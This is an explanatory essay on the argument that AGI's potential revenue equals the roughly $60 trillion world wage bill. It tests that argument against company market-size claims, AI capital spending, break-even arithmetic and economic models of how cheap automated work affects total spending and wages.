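# The argument that AGI's prize equals the world wage bill

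## The calculation and who has made it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most paid work at human level or better. One argument for spending heavily on it starts from the world's wage bill, the roughly $60 trillion that workers receive each year in pay and benefits. Its proponents reason that if AGI could do most of that work, its sellers could earn a similar amount, so even a modest chance of winning a modest share would justify spending trillions of dollars on AI today. Founders, investors and AI researchers have made versions of this argument. Figures of a similar size reached the stock market in 2026, when SpaceX and, according to press reports, Anthropic each estimated a total addressable market (TAM) of around $30 trillion. A TAM is the yearly revenue a seller would have if it won every customer in its market.

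Mechanize, a startup that launched in April 2025 with the goal of automating all human work, stated the argument most plainly. The company called its market "absurdly large" because workers in the United States earn about $18 trillion a year in total, and workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported both the figures and the reaction. Tamay Besiroglu, who launched Mechanize, had co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, and the Epoch researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett joined the new company. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, and other critics questioned Epoch's integrity. The $60 trillion figure is Mechanize's description of its own market, so Epoch's research is not a reason to trust it, but anyone can recalculate it from public statistics.

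### From world output to $60 trillion

The wage bill equals an economy's output multiplied by its labor share, the fraction of income that goes to workers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, puts world output at $120 trillion a year. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM* cites a World Bank figure of about $115 trillion. Mechanize's $60 trillion is a sound estimate of what human work now earns. It is 50 percent of the higher output figure and 52 percent of the lower, which fits estimates by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, that labor's share of world income is a little over half. The American figure of $18 trillion also holds up, at 55 percent of current US output of $32.5 trillion and a somewhat larger share of the smaller output of early 2025.

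The world wage bill includes more than paychecks. Statisticians who estimate the labor share add employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance, and an allowance for the self-employed. A farmer's income is partly pay for labor and partly a return on the land, and farm accounts don't separate the two, so the labor part is an estimate. This matters for the argument because a large part of the workforce in poor countries is self-employed, and a family farm has no payroll that an AI company could compete for. The conversion into dollars also matters, because very many people's wages are so low in dollars that a machine would have to be extremely cheap to undercut them.

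Much of the world's work is also manual. Besiroglu said that Mechanize would focus first on white-collar jobs, since manual ones would require robots, and a smaller sum, the pay of white-collar workers, is often used instead of the full wage bill. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who rejects the argument, puts that sum at about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide (*The AGI Windfall Mirage*, 2026). A careful count would multiply the number of people in each office occupation by their average pay. Graylin's figures are both exactly half of Mechanize's, which looks more like a rule of thumb, though they are adequate as order-of-magnitude estimates.

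### The four premises

The wage bill is a fact about the present. Getting from it to a case for investment takes four premises:

1. AGI will be able to do most paid work.
2. Buyers will pay for that work roughly what they now pay workers.
3. The companies that sell AI will keep a large part of the money.
4. Even a small probability of this outcome, or a small share of the market, is therefore worth a very large investment.

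Many critics grant premise 1, at least for the sake of discussion, and argue about the money. Besiroglu's remarks leave some doubt about how widely that premise holds. He told TechCrunch that human wages could rise under automation because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform." AI sellers would not get the part of the wage bill that those people earn.

Critics who expect the sum to shrink as work becomes cheap reject premise 2, which is about price. Employers pay an accountant's salary because accountants are scarce. If copies of an AI accountant cost little to run, competing sellers may bid the price down toward the running cost. Whether total spending then grows or shrinks depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Spending grows if this elasticity is above one and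 shrinks if it is below one. The outcome also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input, such as labor, with another, such as capital.

The dispute over who would receive the money concerns premise 3. Value capture is the share of the value a product creates that its seller keeps. Rivals can reduce this share by undercutting the seller, including rivals that offer open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone with the hardware run them. Suppliers of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems, can raise their prices. Buyers may also keep most of the gain as consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay.

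Any weakness in the first three premises also weakens premise 4, because the quantities multiply. A one-in-ten chance of a tenth of $60 trillion a year is worth $600 billion a year on average. That would support a great deal of capital expenditure (capex), the spending on chips, data centers and other long-lived assets. But if the price of the work fell by nine-tenths and its volume stayed the same, the same odds would be worth $60 billion a year. Critics who accept the odds can still object to the timing, since a payoff fifteen years away is worth much less to an investor than the same payoff in five.

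### Wage bill, market, revenue, profit and valuation

People who make the argument tend to switch between five quantities. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a convenient example. Its revenue, profit and valuation below come from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and its total addressable market (TAM) comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
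| Wage bill | All pay that workers receive in a year | About $60 trillion worldwide |
| TAM | Yearly revenue of a seller that won every customer | Over $30 trillion |
| Revenue | What customers actually pay the seller | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Profit | What remains after costs | $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Valuation | What investors would pay for the whole company, given the profits they expect | $1.5 to $1.7 trillion under discussion in October 2026 |

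A valuation is a price at one moment, while the other four are amounts earned or paid over a period. A $2 trillion valuation therefore doesn't mean that a company has captured 7 percent of a $30 trillion market.

A hypothetical example shows how much smaller one seller's profit can be than the wages now paid for the work AI could do. Suppose AI can do half of all paid work. At today's wages, that is a $30 trillion market. If AI does the work for a tenth of the wage and the amount of work stays the same, sellers take in $3 trillion in total. A seller with a third of those sales has $1 trillion in revenue and, at a 30 percent margin, $300 billion in profit.

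Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, does the calculation in reverse in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), starting from a price of $2 trillion for Anthropic. Damodaran allows the company a generous after-tax operating margin of 30 percent and assumes that investors require a return of 10 percent a year. To justify the price, Anthropic would need yearly revenue of close to $1.2 trillion if the AI market takes ten years to mature, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. The invented seller above, with its $30 trillion market, would therefore be worth slightly less than $2 trillion.

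Damodaran assumes that all AI product and service companies together are priced at $5 trillion and earn a 20 percent margin. To justify that price, they would need $5 trillion in revenue after ten years or more than $8 trillion after fifteen. The ten-year figure is about 8 percent of today's wage bill. Investors can pay current prices without expecting AI sellers to collect anything close to $60 trillion, but they must expect revenue far beyond what businesses now spend on software.

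### From software budgets to payrolls

The comparison with wages is older than Mechanize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that white-collar workers worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and argued that automating even a fraction of their jobs would pay for a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

Some venture investors reason the same way. A software company ordinarily measures its market by what businesses spend on software. The analyst Ben Bajarin puts that spending at almost $1.5 trillion a year for businesses outside China (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture firm Backed VC, told Nolan that an AI product that does a job from beginning to end has a different market, "essentially the labor market for that work output." The world's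 wage bill is about forty times Bajarin's figure, so the choice between the two measures largely determines the result, before any estimate of price or market share.

Companies going public had stretched their total addressable market (TAM) before AI. When Uber listed its shares in 2019, it claimed a market of $6 trillion, which included the value of every mile people travel in personal cars and on public transport. The office-rental company WeWork claimed $3 trillion in an offering it later abandoned. In *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, Dina (2026) treats both as precursors to the current claims. Uber's method closely resembles the wage-bill calculation, since both count the full value of everything the product might conceivably replace.

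SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, went much further. In April, Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) reported that the company's draft filing put its total addressable market (TAM) at up to $28.5 trillion. SpaceX repeated the number in its public filing of May 20 and called the market the largest of its kind in human history. Space accounts for $370 billion of it, and internet and phone connections for $1.6 trillion. AI makes up the remaining $26.5 trillion, including $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications" (Fortune, 2026).

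The source of the $22.7 trillion figure has to be inferred. Graylin reasons that the world market for information technology and software is only $5 to $6 trillion, so the rest must represent the wages of white-collar workers whom AI would replace. Cape Fear Advisors attribute the figure to the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that Saudi Arabia and several other states founded in 2020. It measured the world's digital economy at approximately $22.7 trillion, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the organization's report among its 41 sources. The measure covers all activity that relies on digital technology or gains significantly from it, including online shopping, digital banking and telecommunications.

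The matching number makes this the better explanation, even though SpaceX said its estimates exclude China and Russia and the organization's figure covers the whole world. If Cape Fear Advisors are right, SpaceX's TAM is a different total that happens to be similar in size, so it does not independently confirm the wage-bill calculation.

A smaller part of the same estimate, $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure, has a problem that bears directly on premise 2. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reconstruction, SpaceX multiplied the expected number of AI chips in 2030 by the 2025 rental price of $3.33 an hour. That price had been about $8 in early 2023. With a 2030 price of $1.75, in line with the decline so far, the estimate would be roughly half as large. SpaceX warned investors not to give its market estimates undue weight, and Damodaran called the AI portion "more hallucination than estimate."

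Anthropic's figure is more clearly connected to wages. In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the company expected to tell investors its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. They said Anthropic started from all the work AI models could complete, whereas a software company would have started from software sales. Dina compares the figure with the $2.4 trillion that 191 listed American technology companies took in during the previous year, less than a twelfth as much. The reported figure predates Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on October 26, and should not be presented as a quotation from it.

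The figure drew ridicule at once. Fred Hickey, who writes the investment newsletter *The High-Tech Strategist*, noted that the entire US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year, called the claim "nonsense" and predicted that the stock market bubble behind it would collapse. His comparison is a little unfair because it sets a worldwide market against one country's output. $30 trillion is a quarter of world output and half of the world wage bill, a plausible size for the work that a computer program might do. Hickey's suspicion is stronger against premises 2 and 3, since the figure is based on what people now earn for the work and counts all of it as one seller's revenue.

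According to Nolan, Anthropic and its peers argue that their models can increasingly do office tasks from start to finish, whereas earlier business software made workers more productive and seldom replaced them. Brunicki partly defended the figure, saying one could argue that Claude replaces human work when it writes code, and that the market for such a product is then the labor market for that work. But Brunicki also expected cheaper industry-specific models, built on open systems, to make it hard for Anthropic to win a large share. Brunicki said professional investors will read the $30 trillion as something like a mission statement and build their own forecasts from contracts, products and cash flow, while small investors are likelier to take it at face value. The professionals will look harder at targets such as Anthropic's reported ambition of close to $200 billion in annual sales by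 the end of the decade, which is less than 1 percent of the market it was said to be claiming.

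## The case that the wage bill justifies the spending

Supporters of the wage-bill argument expect companies to pay for AI out of their payrolls, which are far larger than their software budgets. A hypothetical company might spend $100,000 a year on an analyst and $3,000 on the analyst's software. A vendor whose system does the analyst's whole job could charge up to $100,000 a year without leaving the company worse off. A small part of the world's payroll could then repay trillions of dollars of investment.

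Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* made this case in 2024, the year before Epoch's co-founder Besiroglu launched Mechanize. The researchers estimated that by 2030 a developer could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing used for the models of the time, on a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. They argued that if AI could effectively replace human labor, it would make sense to invest trillions "to capture even a fraction of this $60T flow." They left out any extra economic growth from AI, which would make the prize larger, as well as how big the fraction would have to be and how likely success was.

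### How much companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year. The research firm TrendForce expects those four companies, Oracle and four Chinese companies to spend a total of $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

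Some of the future spending is already under contract. As of March 2026, Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun, more than twice as much as nine months earlier, according to company filings cited in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

Lee and Greenbaum (2026) of Goldman Sachs estimate in *Tracking Trillions* that the world will spend $7.6 trillion on AI chips, data centers and power between 2026 and 2031. They started from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's chip sales and worked out what buildings and electricity those chips would need. Their total describes what the industry expects to build, and they did not try to forecast whether customers will want it.

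### The share that would repay the investment

As an illustration, suppose that companies spend $3 trillion on chips and data centers, that the equipment lasts five years, and that investors require a return of 10 percent a year. The yearly amount that repays them is the same as the payment on a five-year loan:

$3 trillion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $0.79 trillion

This money has to be left over after running costs such as electricity and staff. If those costs take half of revenue, revenue must reach about $1.6 trillion a year, or 2.6 percent of the $60 trillion wage bill.

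So far the example assumes that AGI is certain and available immediately. If there is only a 20 percent chance that it arrives in time, and investors otherwise lose everything, success must pay five times as much to make up for the failures, and the required share rises to about 13 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other odds and for Lee and Greenbaum's $7.6 trillion. For simplicity, it assumes that all of the $7.6 trillion is in use at once and lasts five years.

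| Chance that AGI arrives in time | Share of the wage bill needed to repay $3 trillion | Share needed to repay $7.6 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 13% |
| 20% | 13% | 33% |
| 10% | 26% | 67% |
| 5% | 53% | More than the whole wage bill |

These shares are for all AI sellers combined. Thirteen percent of the wage bill is $7.9 trillion a year, about five times what businesses outside China now spend on software. Still, a supporter can fairly say that this leaves seven-eighths of the wage bill untouched. The calculation also keeps the wage bill at its present size, which assumes that buyers will pay today's wages for an AI's work.

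The equipment's lifetime matters less than the odds of achieving AGI. Lee and Greenbaum give four to six years as the usual estimate for AI chips. If AGI is certain, a four-year life raises the required share for $3 trillion to 3.2 percent, and a six-year life lowers it to 2.3 percent.

### What current spending implies

Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School and an employee of the investment firm Point72, start with the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They ask what the companies' managers must believe for that spending to make sense. Economists call this approach revealed preference, because it infers beliefs from actions.

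The calculation treats 2022, when the five companies spent $155 billion, as a normal year in which purchases only replaced worn-out equipment. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, the companies must have owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent an estimated $2.45 trillion, including $1.09 trillion in 2027, a year for which none of them has issued formal guidance. After replacements, that is enough to expand their stock of equipment to about 2.7 times its old size. In the model, the stock that companies want grows in proportion to the productivity of the AI sector, so the spending breaks even only if that productivity also rises to about 2.7 times its old level.

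A jump of that size would add only about 5 percent to the US economy by 2030, because it happens in a sector that produced about 3 percent of output. AI would then make up 8 percent of output. The companies' spending through 2027 is therefore poor evidence that they expect AGI, since a far smaller success would repay it. Wachter and Wachter get more radical outcomes by allowing for another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. One extra jump brings the total gain to 20 percent, and two bring it to 58 percent. They give each jump a 50 percent chance because that expresses the greatest possible uncertainty.

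The method is circular as a defense of the spending. It infers what managers believe by assuming that they are not destroying value, which is what critics dispute. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught in a bubble, as the builders of fiber-optic networks were in the late 1990s. They add that companies in a winner-take-all race can each invest as if they would win, and together build more than the market can repay. Cautious managers could also invest too little.

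The paper's inputs can be used to compare wages with what the equipment must earn. The enlarged stock of equipment is worth about $1.67 trillion. It loses 25 percent of its value a year, and the paper assumes that investors require a 15 percent annual return, so it must earn about $670 billion a year after running costs. Suppose AI could do work for which American employers now pay $8.5 trillion a year, a little less than Graylin's figure for US white-collar pay. The equipment's owners would then need to receive about 8 percent of that pay.

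If running costs take half of revenue, as in the illustration above, sales must equal 16 percent of the pay rather than 8 percent. Employers also won't switch to AI unless they keep some of the savings. If they keep two-thirds, AI has to save them 24 percent of the pay for the sellers to collect even 8 percent. On the other hand, these companies sell worldwide, and the comparison counts only American wages.

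PIMCO, a large investment manager, calculated in 2025 that $200 billion of servers could serve about 4.9 billion people a month, assuming $350,000 per server, machines busy half the time and typical consumer use. At $20 a month each, those users would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year, or 4 percent of US output. If all of this came out of American pay, labor's share of national income would have to fall by 4 percentage points. It fell by 5 points between 2000 and 2010, when companies moved much of US manufacturing abroad. PIMCO concluded that investors must also be counting on AI to create new products and ideas.

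The comparison gives a useful sense of scale, but the $1.2 trillion is a poor measure of what the industry needs, because it is just the servers' capacity multiplied by a subscription price. Under the assumptions of the five-year illustration, $200 billion of servers must earn only about $53 billion a year after running costs. PIMCO's 4-point fall in labor's share is also too small for the scenario it describes, because it would leave employers with no savings. If AI sellers kept a third of the savings and still collected $1.2 trillion, labor's share would have to fall by about 12 points.

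Goldman Sachs has published the most reassuring estimate. Edwards (2025), in *Don’t fear the AI bubble*, reported that the bank's economists put the present value of the extra income AI would bring to owners of capital in the United States at $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. Present value is future income discounted to what it is worth today. The economists also noted that AI investment was below 1 percent of US output, compared with 2 to 5 percent in earlier technology booms.

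Rising spending has since taken up much of that margin. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4 percent of US output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier level. Lee and Greenbaum's $7.6 trillion cost estimate, which came seven months after the $8 trillion benefit estimate, is nearly as large. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the cost is global and undiscounted while the benefit covers only the United States. Still, a surplus that looked comfortable in 2025 now depends on results in the upper part of the bank's range or on large gains abroad. The $8 trillion also goes to all owners of capital, including shareholders of the companies that buy AI, and the economists called the eventual winners "less clear."

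### Models that favor far more spending

Epoch AI used its GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) to calculate how much the world should invest in AI, and the result was many times what companies now spend.

The technical paper *GATE* (2025) models automation in three steps. First, investment in chips, data centers and research produces "effective compute," a measure that combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of hardware and software. Second, training with more compute yields AI that can do a larger fraction of all work tasks, while the compute left for running the AI determines how many "digital workers" are available for those tasks. Third, digital workers, people and ordinary capital together produce the world's output, part of which is reinvested in AI. The model solves for the investment path that gives households the most valuable consumption over time.

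In the model's default run, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report an optimal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025 alone, about 65 times what the five American companies spent that year. The figure is so large because the model puts the wage-bill argument in mathematical form. Workers worldwide earn on the order of $50 trillion a year by their estimate, and full automation would turn much of that into income from AI, so every year by which investment brings automation forward is worth a great deal.

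Potlogea and Ho tested whether more realistic investors would spend much less. They first assumed that developers miss out on most of the benefits of their research, which barely changed the result. When they then assumed an even chance that AI could never do more than 30 percent of tasks, initial investment fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. They could not fully explain why actual investment is so much lower, but took the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little.

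That evidence is weak. The same default settings produce economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, describes the initial outlay as unrealistic and traces it to assumptions such as AI being able to replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. Unlike a real investor, the model's decision-maker is a single planner who counts every benefit to households, and the model has no competing companies or prices. A company's shareholders benefit only from what customers pay it, so an investment that is excellent for the world could still be ruinous for them.

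Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, reached a similar conclusion with much simpler arithmetic. In October 2024, he said that artificial superintelligence would require 200 million chips and $9 trillion of cumulative capital spending. TelecomTalk's *Expect Artificial Super Intelligence by 2035, Says SoftBank CEO* reports his estimate that the technology could earn as much as $4 trillion in profit every year if it replaced 5 percent of world output in ten years. Vulcan Post quotes Son calling 5 percent "the most negative critics' view" and the $9 trillion "small money."

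The investment pays off on those numbers. With a five-year life and a 10 percent return, $9 trillion requires about $2.4 trillion a year, well below $4 trillion. But Son left out the chance of failure. If failure means earning nothing, the plan breaks even only when the chance of success is about 60 percent, which many critics would not consider a pessimistic assumption.

Son raised the figures in July 2026. *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’* (Ono, 2026) reported that he estimated investment of almost $5 trillion a year and forecast that AI-related industries would replace about 20 percent of world output in 2040. *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*, in The Next Web, reported that he called the yearly cost "a rounding error" without explaining how he had arrived at it. Twenty percent of today's world output is about $24 trillion, so $5 trillion would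 be about a fifth of the industry's revenue. It would still be about a tenth if world output doubled by 2040.

### Chips that wear out before AGI arrives

Chips bought in 2026 will mostly be obsolete by about 2031. If AGI arrives later than that, it will run on other chips, and today's buyers will have to pay again. Even a moderate delay is expensive. Suppose that in the $3 trillion illustration AGI arrives after three years and the equipment earns nothing until then. Investors would have only two years to recover their money, so the required share of the wage bill would rise from 2.6 percent to 7.7 percent, or from 13 percent to 38 percent at 20 percent odds.

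Supporters reply that the equipment earns money in the meantime, which is a good reply in principle. If ordinary AI products covered half of the $0.79 trillion a year whether or not AGI arrived, the share needed from AGI at 20 percent odds would halve, to under 7 percent. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reported in September 2025 that AI developers' revenue was tripling every year, a trend that would take it past hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

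For now, AI revenue is much too small. Half of $0.79 trillion is about $400 billion a year after running costs, while Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion before running costs. The largest cloud companies can draw on income from advertising, retail and ordinary cloud services, but that money is also limited. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reported that capex would take nearly all of these companies' operating cash flow (the cash left after the costs of running the business) in 2026.

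Old chips may also stay useful for longer than skeptics expect. Lee and Greenbaum point out that customers still pay high rents for Nvidia's A100 and H100, which are several generations old, and that these rents imply a working life of at least five to six years. However, the current shortage of computing capacity may be keeping rents high. Data center buildings typically last about 20 years and power systems 25 or more, so part of the investment would remain if AGI arrived later. But Lee and Greenbaum warn that some data centers designed less than two years ago may already be inadequate for the newest chips.

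Another reply is that companies that build early gain customers, experience and a lead over their rivals. That can be a sound reason for one company to invest, but it can't justify the total spending, because the companies can't all be ahead of one another. A better reply is that nobody has to commit the full sum at the start. Companies buy equipment year by year and can stop if progress disappoints, so they risk less than they would on a single $3 trillion bet. However, long contracts such as Microsoft's leases can make it much harder to stop.

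### Small probabilities and huge prizes

An argument that multiplies a huge prize by a small probability can seem to justify almost any outlay. Pascal's wager works this way, with an infinite reward in heaven outweighing any doubt about whether God exists. The economist Servaas Storm (2026) makes a related complaint in *Russell’s Teapot*, comparing AI executives' predictions to Bertrand Russell's china teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to find. Being unable to disprove that the teapot exists is no reason to believe in it.

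The objection is weaker than it looks against the plain wage-bill argument, because the $60 trillion prize is finite. In the illustration, the probability of success multiplied by the share of the wage bill captured must be at least 2.6 percent for the investment to break even. If AGI has a 2 percent chance of arriving in time, the investment loses money on average even if AI sellers collect every dollar that workers now earn. An investment of $7.6 trillion needs odds better than about one in fifteen. The objection is much stronger when supporters add explosive growth to the prize, as in GATE, where the optimal investment is still 15 percent of world output even with a 50 percent chance that AI never gets past 30 percent of tasks.

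Supporters also reply that people can estimate the probability and the share instead of making them up. This is partly true of the probability. Wachter and Wachter cite the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in March 2026 put the median date for AGI at about 2028 and gave roughly a 75 percent chance of its arriving by 2031. They also cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, who gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Outperforming people at every task is a stricter test than doing most paid work, and the survey predates much of the recent progress, so its odds are probably too low for this purpose. At a 75 percent chance, repaying $3 trillion would require 3.5 percent of the wage bill, and at a 10 percent chance it would require 26 percent. These estimates are far apart but still rule out some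 answers, contrary to what Storm's teapot comparison implies.

The share is harder to estimate, because nobody has yet sold a system that can do most paid work. It depends on what such work will cost and how much of the price the sellers can keep, and we can't work out either from today's wages. Storm cites a survey in which about 80 percent of firms using AI reported no measurable effect on productivity or employment over three years. That is a fair warning about how slowly businesses turn AI into profit, but it doesn't settle the size of the share, because the survey concerns products far weaker than AGI.

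Even with good estimates, an average return matters most to investors who can afford to lose their money. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the investment fails four times out of five. A pension fund with 1 percent of its money in AI can accept that risk for a large enough prize. A lender to a data center can't, because it earns only interest if AGI succeeds and may lose the loan if it doesn't.

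## Whether the sum survives when work becomes cheap

A wage bill is the average pay for an hour of work multiplied by the hours people work. AGI would lower the price of work and increase the amount done, so buyers could end up spending more or less than today's $60 trillion. The total depends on how much more work people want once it is cheap, and on whether the other things that production needs also become more plentiful.

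### Spending in one market

Suppose companies spend $10 billion a year on human translators, and AI starts to do equally good work at a fraction p of the old price. If the price elasticity of demand is e, customers buy p^(−e) times as much translation. Spending is price times quantity, which gives

new spending = old wage bill × p^(1−e)

At a tenth of the old price, the results are:

| Elasticity of demand | Amount of translation bought | Spending |
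| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | $3.2 billion (32%) |
| 1 | 10 times as much | $10 billion (100%) |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | $31.6 billion (316%) |

Elasticity is probably low for tax returns, since a company files one a year no matter how little accountants charge. It is probably higher for software, because many businesses want programs they can't afford to commission.

The cheaper the work, the more the elasticity matters. When GPT-5 was current, Epoch AI estimated that the model could do some debugging tasks for $1 to $10 that would take an engineer an hour, at a wage of $50 to $100. That puts the new price between 1 and 20 percent of the old one. At 1 percent, spending falls to a tenth of its old level if the elasticity is 0.5, and rises to ten times its old level if the elasticity is 1.5.

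The buyer's price also includes any human help the AI needs. If the AI charges 1 percent of the engineer's pay and a person spends six minutes checking the result, the buyer pays 11 percent of the old price. With an elasticity of one, total spending stays the same, but the AI seller receives only one-eleventh of it.

### Spending across the whole economy

The formula for one market takes people's incomes and all other prices as given. AGI would change those too, so economists turn to a production function, an equation for how much an economy makes from its labor and capital. The standard one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

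Y = A × L^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor and K is capital, such as buildings and machines. The exponent on L is also labor's share of income, here two-thirds. Suppose that AGI supplies seven digital workers for every human worker, all equally capable, while capital and technology stay the same. Labor is then eight times as large, and output rises to 8^(2/3) = 4 times its old level.

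Labor still receives two-thirds of income, so total payments for work also rise fourfold. Eight times as many workers share that money, so each earns half the old wage. Humans together get half of the original wage bill, and AI workers get 3.5 times as much as the original bill. If the original bill is $60 trillion a year, AI workers get $210 trillion a year.

The elasticity of substitution in a Cobb-Douglas economy is one. If it is 0.5, extra workers are a poorer replacement for missing equipment, like eight cooks sharing one stove. With output, labor and capital all starting at 1, the equation becomes

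Y = 1 ÷ [(2/3)/L + (1/3)/K]

Eight times the labor now raises output by a factor of only 2.4, and labor's share of income drops from 67 to 20 percent. Total payments for work fall by 28 percent, and pay per worker falls by 91 percent. Payments for AI labor equal 63 percent of the original wage bill, or about $38 trillion. The next table extends both examples to other amounts of labor, with payments shown as multiples of the original wage bill.

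| Labor, relative to today | All payments for work, Cobb-Douglas | AI's part | All payments for work, elasticity 0.5 | AI's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.59 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 4 times | 2.52 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 8 times | 4.00 | 3.50 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 100 times | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With the lower elasticity, AI's income peaks at three-quarters of the original wage bill, when there are three AI workers for every human. Beyond that point, each additional AI worker lowers that income. Output never exceeds three times its old level, however many AI workers are added.

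The two economies differ so much because capital is fixed. If capital also grew eightfold, both would produce eight times as much at unchanged wages, and AI would receive seven times the original wage bill. The assumed labor share matters less, though two-thirds is high for the world as a whole. With a share of one-half, payments for work rise to 2.8 times their original level in the Cobb-Douglas case and fall by 60 percent in the other.

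### The case for vast output and falling wages

In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham argues that standard economic models "go bananas" once AI can do everything a person can, including physical tasks through a robot. He starts with 100 million AI workers, about the number of Nvidia H100-equivalent chips he expects to exist in 2030, and assumes that they double every year. If all of them worked in the United States, the effective labor force would soon double every year. He puts the resulting growth in output at a third a year, but the Cobb-Douglas function he uses gives 59 percent. Capital then grows because a richer economy can invest more, and before long output also doubles every year. Automated research speeds up technology too, until land, energy and minerals set a limit. Similar reasoning produces the explosive growth in Epoch's GATE model.

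Matthew Barnett (2025) argues that wages would fall, a claim Cunningham does not make. He wrote *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* for Epoch AI three months before Mechanize launched. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output that one more worker adds, which shrinks as labor grows faster than capital. Companies can multiply AI workers about as fast as they can make chips, but doubling physical capital such as the American railroad network would take a huge planning effort.

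Barnett calls this simple version potentially misleading because AI workers would also build factories and improve technology, so wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives. But technology must eventually approach physical limits, and investment can't create more land. Human wages could then fall below what a person needs to survive, since an AI worker needs energy but no food. Barnett gave this about a one-in-three chance of happening within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

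A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least inferior to AI. Barnett accepts that trade would still benefit both sides, but points out that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. His forecast covers only wages, and people might still live well on dividends, government support or charity.

If AI is a perfect substitute for a worker, the human wage equals the price of AI work. Barnett's wage forecast is therefore also a forecast of what companies like Mechanize could charge. They could not count on charging today's salaries, but their market could still exceed $60 trillion if the volume of work grew faster than its price fell, as in the Cobb-Douglas example.

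### Bottlenecks, slow adoption and human service

Skeptics think the low-substitution example is closer to the truth, because when one kind of work becomes cheap, other inputs become the bottleneck. Even if architectural drawings were free, building a house would still require electricians, materials and a permit. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. They note that published estimates range from below one to above one, so the evidence allows this assumption but doesn't require it.

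AI's share of spending can fall sharply as its work gets cheaper. Suppose AI can do the work that accounts for 80 percent of spending, and the price of that work falls to a tenth of the price of everything else. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI's share drops from 80 to 56 percent, and the share going to the remaining human work rises from 20 to 44 percent. At a hundredth of the price, AI's share is only 29 percent. Korinek and colleagues count 62 percent of US workers in cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work, so the physical jobs alone could be a considerable bottleneck.

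Cunningham replies that if a task still needs a human, AGI hasn't arrived, because he defines AGI as AI that can do every task. Investors usually mean AI that can do most paid work, and the tasks it can't do may be the ones that become expensive. Under either definition, power lines and copper can remain scarce.

Preferences for human service raise a similar problem. People may pay extra for a human teacher or therapist even if they can't tell the human from an AI. Cunningham thinks the trend of the last 200 years has been away from such preferences, since people now buy furniture from catalogs and listen to recorded music. He adds that these preferences affect labor's share of income, while the output of all other goods keeps doubling. This supports his claim about output but does little to support the wage-bill argument, because sellers' revenue depends on how much customers spend. An economy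 could produce thirty times as many legal documents and spend less on them than it does now.

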